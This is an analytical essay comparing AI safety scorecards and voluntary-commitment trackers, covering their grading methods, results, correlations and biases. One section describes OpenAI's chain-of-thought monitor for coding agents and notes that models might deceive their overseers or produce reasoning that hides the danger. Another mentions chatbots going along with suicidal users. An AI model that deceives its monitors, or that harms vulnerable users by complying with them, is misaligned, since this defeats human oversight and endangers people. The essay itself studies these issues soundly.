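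Anthropic came first in this domain with a B-, even though reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Krishan's article about the Index, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), centres on this contradiction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such a use would not break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. All nine companies had a military indicator on their sheets, but reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. Readers who care mainly about military use will therefore learn more from the evidence than from the domain grade.

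Anthropic's B in governance is partly due to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a growing share of the company's board. Most of the domain is about whistleblowing, however, and several companies' policies looked better than their treatment of employees who spoke up.

Information Sharing was the strongest domain for most companies. Only Anthropic published both the standing instructions it gives its models and a detailed account of how the models are supposed to behave. The domain also includes lobbying, which Stein-Perlman had left out of his rebuilt scorecard. Reviewers marked OpenAI down for opposing California's Senate Bill 53 and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund. They also saw a gap between the public statements of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Google's behavior when governments proposed rules.

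### Existential safety

The highest grade for existential safety was a D+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The panel found that none of the top three had an explicit strategy for keeping control of AI systems that match or surpass people. The three scored higher than the rest mainly because they had published more research and given more support to outside researchers.

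The grading sheets include a count of each company's research publications from 2023 to May 2026 that might help prevent extreme harm. Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it. Anthropic had 46 publications, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4, and the other four companies had none. The count evidently didn't determine the grade on its own, since OpenAI finished ahead of Google DeepMind with 12 fewer publications. It also doesn't measure whether the research would work on a more capable model, or whether the company uses it.

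Some companies described actual controls. OpenAI uses an AI system to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The monitor reviews everything an agent writes and does, including its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model produces while working toward an answer), and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Anthropic promised to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for signs of trouble. But it also concedes in its framework that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that capable models might deceive the people relying on them.

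Reviewers doubted the methods too. One argued against relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". That is a fair complaint about a tool that only reveals a model's bad intentions, but it is less convincing against monitoring in general, since a monitor that catches an agent before it acts could prevent the damage if someone can stop the agent. Another objection was that a model's chain of thought may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a monitor could read all of it and still miss the danger.

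A reviewer also questioned alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The reviewer argued that in cases such as suicides after long chatbot conversations, alignment might be working "too well", because the model goes along with whatever the user wants. One could equally call this a failure of alignment, since no company set out to build a chatbot that encourages suicidal people. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects the grade because a reviewer who thinks alignment research addresses the wrong problem will give companies less credit for doing it.

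The grading scale leaves a lot of room for such differences. An A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, and none of the nine companies had published any quantitative plan. A B requires technical methods "likely to prevent catastrophic risks", which may not exist yet. A C requires only a basic strategy, with general preparedness, a research focus and "limited technical or measurable safeguards". That description seems to fit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fairly well. A different panel could have given all three a C on the same evidence, and it would have been hard to prove either panel wrong.

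Z.ai's F comes partly from secrecy, though nobody on the panel could say how much. The company told the institute that it had an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk. It also said that it logged all internal use of its models and analysed the logs for unexpected behaviour. The reviewers may have been right to give little credit for a strategy they couldn't read.

### The limits the institute admits

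The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to distinguish secrecy from poor safety practice. It also can't independently verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

The index leaves out some practices. Companies rarely reveal enough about their security for the institute to assess how well they protect their model weights from theft, so it looks instead at whether they test their models for skill at cyberattacks. This is a poor substitute, since a company might test its models' hacking skills thoroughly and still leave its own servers badly protected. Safety culture is another gap, and the institute accepts that its focus on documents may undervalue it.

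The institute also says benchmarks and recorded incidents probably understate the harm AI already does, for example to education or to people's ability to think for themselves. These effects are hard to measure, and even harder to attribute to one company.

The grades also become more outdated as time passes after the cut-off date. The panel graded the companies' testing mainly on released models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its grades predate the Hugging Face break-in and, like Stein-Perlman's, the first embedded evaluators. Accounting for these developments in a new edition might well change the risk assessment grades, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

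The AI Safety Index also contains some careless errors. The executive summary refers to "eight companies" but lists nine. The survey supposedly has 35 questions, but the sections in the table of contents add up to 34, and one citation refers to question 44. These errors don't change any grades, but readers have to trust the same staff to have summarised hundreds of pages of company documents correctly.

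### Seven people, one published average

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a domain grade of C means that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F. Some comments do show disagreement. On governance, for instance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

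The institute also doesn't say how many people graded each domain. If all seven had graded every domain, one reviewer who raised OpenAI by a full letter in a single domain would have added 1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.024, to its overall score, enough to reach the cutoff for a C+. With fewer graders per domain, each would have had more influence. One reviewer's judgment is much less likely to explain the gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI.

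Experts may be franker when a company can't identify who gave it a failing grade. But the institute could preserve that confidentiality and still publish the number of graders and the spread of grades for each domain. Without those figures, readers can't tell which grades the panel agreed on and which were compromises. The institute does acknowledge that its reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments and that letting them set the weights makes full consistency impossible.

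### A campaigner that grades

Besides grading AI companies, the Future of Life Institute lobbies governments, gives grants and campaigns for much stricter limits on AI. One of the Index's indicators comes directly from this work and records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

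The Future of Life Institute organised that statement itself, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and its newsletter urged readers to sign and share it. The indicator's description omits this. Z.ai was the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive had signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of their leaders had.

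A company's willingness to accept limits on the most dangerous systems is relevant to its safety, but the indicator measures support for one policy, written by the organisation doing the grading. A company could favour a different way of slowing down, such as a treaty with a licensing system, and get no credit for it.

Another indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. This one is easier to justify because the answers contain facts that outsiders could not otherwise get. But a company that refuses scores lower both on this indicator and on any others where its answers would have shown good practice.

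These two indicators probably had a small effect. If reviewers weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, which they didn't have to do, moving from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13 to a company's overall score. That is too little to change the top four, but it could change the grade of a company near a boundary. xAI, which had answered the survey in 2025, missed a D- by 0.05. On the same assumption, full marks for answering in 2026 would have added about 0.07, enough for a D-.

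The choice of reviewers is open to a similar objection. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the panel grades companies partly on whether they support such regulation. Nobody outside the project knows whether she graded that domain. Another reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades. However, Trager regularly advises industry leaders as well as governments, so not all the reviewers keep their distance from the companies.

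In response to concerns about bias, the institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest and left all the scoring to them. It also published the grading sheets and survey responses, so readers can check the same evidence. It disclosed far more about this evidence than about its reviewers' votes. These measures are a decent defence of the evidence but a weaker one of the choices made before grading, because the institute picked both the indicators and the panel. An equally qualified group with different views on superintelligence might have graded existential safety less harshly, though it seems unlikely to have put xAI or Mistral ahead of Anthropic.

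### Mistral's objection

Few companies have publicly disputed their grades in any detail. The main exception is Mistral, which told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models (carried by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their leading models closed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was very disappointed by Mistral's last place and that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without an answer.

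Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is extremely difficult once the weights are public. But openness also helped Mistral in some parts of the assessment. According to the grading sheet for existential safety, Mistral's published weights give outside researchers deep access to its models, which closed companies offer to very few people.

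The objection also explains little of the gap between Mistral and other open developers. Z.ai and Alibaba release open models too, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F, partly because its models did badly on safety benchmarks. Releasing weights also doesn't prevent a company from writing a safety framework. Mistral agreed to publish one when it signed international commitments first announced at the Seoul summit in 2024, but it hadn't done so by June 2026.

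## Scoring safety frameworks against a fixed rubric, and how far scorecards agree

SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind the Index's four indicators on safety frameworks, gives individual graders much less discretion in its own ratings than the Index does. Its staff score 65 criteria with fixed weights and publish a reason for every score.

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale out of 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own account of them, reports that every company was still far from strong risk management, which required a score above 4. The staff had read all the public documents they could find, including system cards and research papers. For the July 2025 ratings, they read only safety frameworks and switched to percentages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) explains the method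 in full and applies it to twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute mentions a further update of SaferAI's ratings in July 2026.

### From a framework to a percentage

SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
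- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, called its risk tolerance, and the measurable thresholds that follow from it.
- Risk treatment covers security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the public learns.

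Risk analysis is the most demanding of these. A company should state its tolerance, ideally as the probability of a given amount of harm. It then sets a threshold for a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and another for a measurable sign of protection, such as how rarely users bypass the model's safeguards. If the model reaches the danger threshold, the company has to meet the protection threshold or stop. It should also explain why meeting the protection threshold keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. None of the twelve frameworks includes all these steps. For example, no company scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds.

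Each criterion has a checklist and is scored 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that partly addresses it gets 25%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher assigned the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another assigned those for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The published reasons for the scores run to over 100,000 words and include quotations from the frameworks and suggestions for improvement.

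A high score means that a company has described a good process and committed itself to it. SaferAI's staff read only frameworks, so they could not know what a company had implemented. The wording of the scale can mislead readers on this point. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said 100% meant that a company had implemented measures "in an exemplary fashion", and SaferAI's own descriptions of the higher scores also refer to implementation.

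### One criterion in three frameworks

Under criterion 2.1.1.1, a company should define its risk tolerance for every risk it covers, at least in words, for example by describing a scenario.

Meta's framework got the highest score, 75%, for listing "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI gave a number for misuse: more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It got 50% because it set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10%. It tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe", and it declined to set a tolerance for models that pursue their own goals because its thresholds for them were still exploratory.

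These scores are open to argument. Google DeepMind lost credit partly for admitting that some of its thresholds were tentative. Meta named the outcomes it wants to prevent, but not how much risk of them it would accept, which is what a risk tolerance should specify. However, SaferAI's checklist allows a tolerance to be expressed as a scenario, so Meta's score follows from the published rule, and a reader who dislikes the rule can see exactly what to change.

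The next criterion requires a risk tolerance to combine severity with likelihood, and companies lose points on it because they give no probability. No company scored above 10%. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what chance of this it would accept.

Two other criteria concern how the company chose its tolerance, and almost every company scored 0% on both. They reduce Meta's 75% to 22% for risk tolerance as a whole. Its thresholds and its promise to halt development raise that to 27% for the full dimension. Its overall score is the average of the four dimensions, (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) ÷ 4, or about 21%.

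### The results

Stelling and colleagues gave these scores:

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
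| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The July 2025 ratings were very similar: 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Anthropic's score is already out of date, because Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its framework, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates a substantially rewritten version to 24 February 2026.

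Anthropic leads narrowly because of governance. For example, it was the only company to document anything like an executive risk officer, a senior person responsible for risk. Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is even weaker, because doubling the weight of risk treatment would reverse it.

The scores are low partly because of the standard used. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, often by learning from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They defend it by arguing that some AI disasters could be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from them. That is a good reason to want a calculated risk tolerance, but a company can't calculate one if nobody can yet estimate how likely a model is to help cause a catastrophe.

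Other gaps are harder to excuse. Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for involving internal auditors, although any large company knows how to do this. None promised not to interfere with external evaluators' findings. All twelve scored 10% or less for looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk, even though this would mostly require letting testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers.

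Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%. Each commitment behind that score has already been accepted by at least one company. Even Cohere, which came last overall, had the best process for deciding which risks to tackle first.

The true figure is probably higher. The paper puts the ceiling for risk analysis at 28%, the same as OpenAI's score, but it should be higher because another company did much better than OpenAI on one of the criteria. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, got 90% for describing how secure its models must be, and OpenAI got 10%. The paper's text also gives 30% for both the ceiling and Meta, which doesn't match its table. These errors don't change the companies' ranking much.

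### Good research, few promises

When the July 2025 ratings came out, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google had scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. Google DeepMind had fallen from second place in October 2024 to behind OpenAI and Meta. It may have fallen partly because SaferAI stopped counting research papers and system cards.

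SaferAI made that decision partly because large companies publish more, so counting everything would favour them. A paper also shows only that a company did something once. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether it continued.

This is a reasonable way to judge what a company has committed to do, but a poor way to judge how safe the company is. A company that promises a lot will outscore one that promises little, even if its testing is much worse. Companies also rewrite their frameworks, so their promises can be as temporary as research projects.

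A detailed promise may not be a good one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would pass. It could also commit to outside audits but hire an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. SaferAI's criteria would not detect either problem.

The ratings could also encourage companies to write their frameworks to fit the criteria. The paper discloses in a footnote that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Even without favouritism, a company that takes advice from the people who wrote the criteria will probably produce a document that meets more of them. The document may be better as a result, but G42's score is then less useful for comparing it with companies that wrote their frameworks without that help.

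California's Senate Bill 53 gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A cautious lawyer would advise replacing "we will" with "we may", and SaferAI would lower the company's score for the change. The lower score would be informative, since outsiders could no longer hold the company to the promise.

A rubric like SaferAI's provides scores that other people can trace and repeat. If a company changes one paragraph of its framework, the staff can rescore only the relevant criteria, so a change in the total has an identifiable cause. It is less clear that another team would arrive at the same scores. The four researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, which makes the scores consistent but doesn't test whether outside scorers would agree. A disagreement over whether a criterion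 is "partially addressed" or "moderately addressed" is worth 25 points.

### The 2024 grading rubric

An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), gave graders much more freedom. It suggested seven criteria and 21 indicators when only four companies had published a safety framework. The paper offers the rubric for others to use and does not grade any companies.

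Credibility and robustness are the rubric's two criteria for effectiveness, meaning whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. To judge credibility, graders look for a clear explanation of how the company's tests and safeguards would prevent catastrophes, evidence for that explanation, and agreement among experts. To judge robustness, they look for safety margins, overlapping protections, stress tests and regular revisions. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow its framework. The last two criteria, transparency and external scrutiny, concern whether outsiders can verify that it does.

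Graders give each criterion one of six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A company could therefore adopt every current best practice and still miss an A for credibility. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal framework might rule out training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

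The paper suggests three ways to use the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, which keeps the grading independent. In a Delphi study, they would grade separately, meet to discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Or an auditor could apply the rubric with access to confidential information and key staff. The Index's method is closest to the survey. A Delphi study would show how far experts disagreed and whether discussion changed their minds, which the Index doesn't publish.

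Alaga and colleagues list six limits of their rubric:

- It doesn't tell companies which commitments to make, so a bad grade may not help them improve.
- Many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and different graders may give inconsistent grades.
- So much depends on judgment that few people could apply the rubric credibly.
- The list of criteria is probably incomplete.
- Neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart.
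- All seven criteria count equally, although they are unlikely to be equally important.

SaferAI's method deals with some of these. It attaches suggestions to every score, and its weights reflect what its staff consider important, but it doesn't assess whether a framework would work. Stelling and colleagues expect that frameworks with high scores on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics like this one. That seems plausible for a company whose framework is vague about everything, but less so for one that addresses every item and sets its thresholds too high. Testing this would require grading the same frameworks both ways.

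### Do the scorecards agree?

Five companies appear in all three of SaferAI's ratings, AI Lab Watch and the Index. The table shows each company's rank among the five in brackets. The Index scores come from the December 2025 edition, published in the same month as SaferAI's paper.

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 27% (1) | 2.67 (1) |
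| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 17% (3) | 2.31 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 21% (2) | 2.08 (3) |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 5% (4) | 1.10 (5) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | 3% (5) | 1.17 (4) |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The usual formula uses the sum of the squared differences in rank. SaferAI and the Index give Anthropic and OpenAI the same ranks but differ by one place on Google DeepMind, two on Meta and one on xAI, so their correlation is 1 − 6 × (0 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 1) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings put the five companies in the same order, so their correlation with the Index is also 0.7. The correlation is 0.7 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and 0.8 between AI Lab Watch and the Index.

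Five companies are too few for these high figures to show much. Of the 120 ways to order five companies, 14 would match SaferAI's order at least as well as the Index does, so two unrelated orderings would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. All of the agreement also comes from the top two companies. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI alone, the correlation is −0.5.

Small changes in the scores would also change the correlation a lot. If Meta had scored 0.08 more on the Index, it would have passed xAI and the correlation would have been 0.9. If it had also scored two percentage points less with SaferAI, the two rankings would have been identical. Meta overtook xAI in the July 2026 Index, and the correlation between that edition and SaferAI's paper is 0.9.

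Ranks can also hide large disagreements between scorecards. Google DeepMind and Meta had nearly the same score in SaferAI's ratings, but Google DeepMind scored almost twice as high as Meta on the Index and about four times as high on AI Lab Watch.

### Shared sources

Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence that the scorecards were right, because they aren't independent. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute both its indicators and its evidence on the companies' frameworks, though only the institute's panel decided the grades. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. SaferAI's paper cites AI Lab Watch for the claim that xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded thresholds that the company had included in a draft of its framework and later removed.

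Most importantly, all three rely largely on what the companies publish. If a company misreports a test in its system card, AI Lab Watch and the Index could both credit the result, and their agreement would show only that they had read the same document. Companies that write a lot about safety also give every grader more to reward. Anthropic came first on all three, which could mean it is the most careful company, the best documented one, or both.

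Agreement rules out some mistakes. If one scorer had misread OpenAI's framework, or had an unusual dislike of xAI, its scores would probably differ from the others'. Because the graders share so much evidence, their disagreements must come largely from how they used it, not from one of them having secret information.

### Why graders disagree

Raters of corporate sustainability have the same problem on a larger scale. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Differences in measurement (how an agency assesses a given subject) accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in scope (which subjects it includes) for 38%, and differences in weight (how much each subject counts) for 6%.

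Differences in scope explain much of the disagreement between the two scorecards over Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind finished 16 points ahead of Meta on AI Lab Watch, with risk assessment contributing 7.6 of those points and safety research 3.9, together about 70% of the gap. Both categories mostly measure what companies have done, which SaferAI ignores unless a company's framework commits it to those actions. Both scorecards could therefore be right about Google DeepMind, which does more than Meta but commits to about as little in its framework.

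Two graders can reach different results even when they use the same indicators. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade, a C+. SaferAI itself scored the three frameworks at 34%, 33% and 20%. A C+ covers a range of scores, so the panel may have seen a small difference that the letters don't show, but SaferAI found a large one. The panel may have been more forgiving than SaferAI's staff, who took off points whenever Google DeepMind left itself discretion. Or the panel's reviewers may have given less weight to governance, where Google DeepMind did worst. Each reviewer chose their own weights, so outsiders can't separate the two explanations.

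Changing the weights would probably matter less, as it did for the sustainability ratings. It can change the order of companies with close scores, such as Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, but it could not put Cohere above Anthropic, which scored higher on all four dimensions. Three scorecards covering a handful of companies provide too little data to calculate reliable percentages for AI graders like those for sustainability raters.

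Berg and his colleagues also found that a rater's general opinion of a firm seemed to affect its scores on particular subjects. Something similar may happen on the Index panel. Anthropic led five of the six Index domains in July 2026, but only two of SaferAI's four dimensions and four of AI Lab Watch's seven categories. Anthropic may actually lead in nearly everything the Index covers, but a reviewer who already regards it as the responsible company could easily give it the benefit of the doubt on a difficult question. A single letter per domain makes that hard to detect. SaferAI's scorers are less prone to this because they have to quote a passage to justify each score.

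### When information is missing

The scorecards differ most on how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies publish little about it. The Index leaves the subject out. AI Lab Watch included it, using a demanding standard based on the world's best hackers, and gave every company between 0% and 5%. SaferAI scores the security measures companies describe in their frameworks, and its scores range from 0% to 74%.

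SaferAI gave Amazon 74%, for nearly three pages of detail that included the names of its encryption standards. Microsoft got 49%, more than Anthropic and OpenAI, which each got 40%. AI Lab Watch had given Microsoft 0%. SaferAI's ranking is closer to what Hendrycks expected when he argued that established technology companies had more experience of protecting valuable systems. But SaferAI scored companies' descriptions of their defences, so a company that keeps its defences secret for good reasons will look worse than one that lists them.

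Giving a zero for missing information assumes the worst about the company. It also gives companies a reason to publish more, which is useful if they can do so safely. Leaving the subject out assumes that the company does as well on it as it does on average elsewhere. If AI Lab Watch had dropped its security category and rescaled the remaining weights, Anthropic would have risen from 27% to 31%, Google DeepMind from 21% to 23% and OpenAI from 17% to 20%.

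Showing a range would be more honest. Security had a weight of 12% on AI Lab Watch, so treating it as completely unknown would put Anthropic between 27% and 39%, Google DeepMind between 20% and 32%, and OpenAI between 17% and 29%. These ranges overlap, so the order of the top three would depend on facts the companies don't disclose. The upper ends are very unlikely, but a range would at least separate what the grader knows from what the grader assumes.

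Missing documents cause a similar problem, because SaferAI rates only companies that have published a framework. Six companies that promised one in Seoul in 2024, including Mistral and Z.ai, had not published it when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, so the table omits them. Cohere did publish one and came last with 8%. The Index, by contrast, gave Mistral an F for having no framework. A reader who looked only at SaferAI's table might think Cohere was the least committed company in the industry, when several others had done even less to keep their promise.

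## Checking companies against their own promises

A broken promise to publish a framework is the easiest to spot, because the company named a document and a deadline, and anyone can look for the document. Most promises take more work to check. A checker finds a dated public statement, decides what would fulfil it, looks for evidence, and records the promise as kept, partly kept or broken.

A company graded against its own promises can't easily dismiss the result as someone else's idea of safety. Mistral could object that the Index's framework didn't suit it, but it chose to sign the Seoul commitments. But companies usually also choose the wording, which can make a promise hard to check. Meta's February 2025 framework, for example, promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable". To show that Meta had broken this promise, a checker would need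 to know what Meta could afford.

A precise promise can be just as hard to check as a vague one if the evidence stays inside the company, as with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research. OpenAI's promise to publish a scorecard with each model was much easier to check, so Stein-Perlman could point out for three months that GPT-4o's was missing.

### The White House commitments

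In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the weights, reward people who report flaws and publish what their models can and can't do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies complied.

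Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies using evidence up to the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and wrote criteria for each. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of their products. A company got this point if it publicly identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

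Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and supplied a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. For comparison, companies earned about half of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. All four discussed the disputed scores until they settled each one.

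OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7%, Microsoft with 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The researchers report an average of 53.3%, but the individual scores they list average 52.5%, and the abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%. There is a small error somewhere, but the average is a little over half in every version.

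Companies did worst on these five indicators:

| Promise | Companies with enough public evidence |
|---|---|
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | Anthropic |
| Share safety information with governments | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Test for every danger named in the commitments | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Google, Inflection |
| Help citizens understand AI | None |

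OpenAI scored one point higher than Anthropic, but that gap is too small to mean much because two careful readers disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. Such disagreement is much less likely to explain the gap between these two companies and those at the bottom of the table.

### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies had deliberately published, and ignored news reports and leaks. A zero means only that they found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly. The scores therefore don't establish that the companies kept about half of their promises.

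The difference matters most for the security of model weights, where the companies did worst. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure appears to be right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two of the three points each, Google and Amazon must have earned one each, and the other eleven companies earned none, for a total of 8 points out of 48. Some of the eleven may have good security that they prefer not to describe. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company had published evidence, so companies can evidently disclose something without helping thieves.

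The next lowest average score was 34.4%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Secrecy is a weaker explanation here, because the indicators concern bug bounties, which work only if people know about them. The eight companies that scored zero probably had no suitable programme.

The scoring also favours the companies. They averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, partly because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got all four points, as many as Apple earned in total. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

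Even a promise that a company clearly kept may not have changed its behaviour. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also how they advertise them. To learn whether the commitments had any effect, a checker would have to know what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report within six months of making a commitment, explaining what they did about it and what they changed. They also want future commitments to define what counts as completion and to fit the company making them, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

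The researchers modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power that went into a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its distribution and effects on society. The index measures only disclosure, not whether a company's practices are good, so a company could in principle score well by describing poor practices in full. But measuring only disclosure also avoids the problem with a zero in the White House study, since a company that keeps its security secret does lack transparency, whatever its reasons.

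### The Seoul deadline

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 was easier to check because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies for assessing severe risks, with "red lines" that their models shouldn't cross, by 10 February 2025. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post welcoming the promise, complained that people paid almost no attention to what such policies said or whether companies followed them.

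The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, tried to fix this with a public tracker, grading each company's policy as written and, where it found evidence, as implemented. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The nonprofit also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

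The count of ten is more useful than the letter grades because readers can check whether a company published a policy and whether a required part is missing. A B- also depends on how good the grader thinks the policy is. The tracker's creator called it "one opinionated take" and advised people not to take the grades too seriously. A simple yes or no isn't enough either. Meta had published a framework shortly before the deadline, but The Midas Project still counted it among the ten.

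By December 2025, four more companies had made the same promise, bringing the total to twenty. METR counted only twelve published frameworks, so at least eight companies had still not published one. xAI was among the ten that fell short in February and published its framework late; the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed it as published by November.

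Mistral still had no safety framework in June 2026. The next month it told Axios that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That might be a good argument for a framework that gives customers more of the responsibility.

Outsiders have much more trouble checking whether a company follows its safety framework than whether it has published one. The Future of Life Institute relied partly on the companies' own answers to its survey. In November 2025 it listed Anthropic and xAI as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks and OpenAI as still doing so. It couldn't tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

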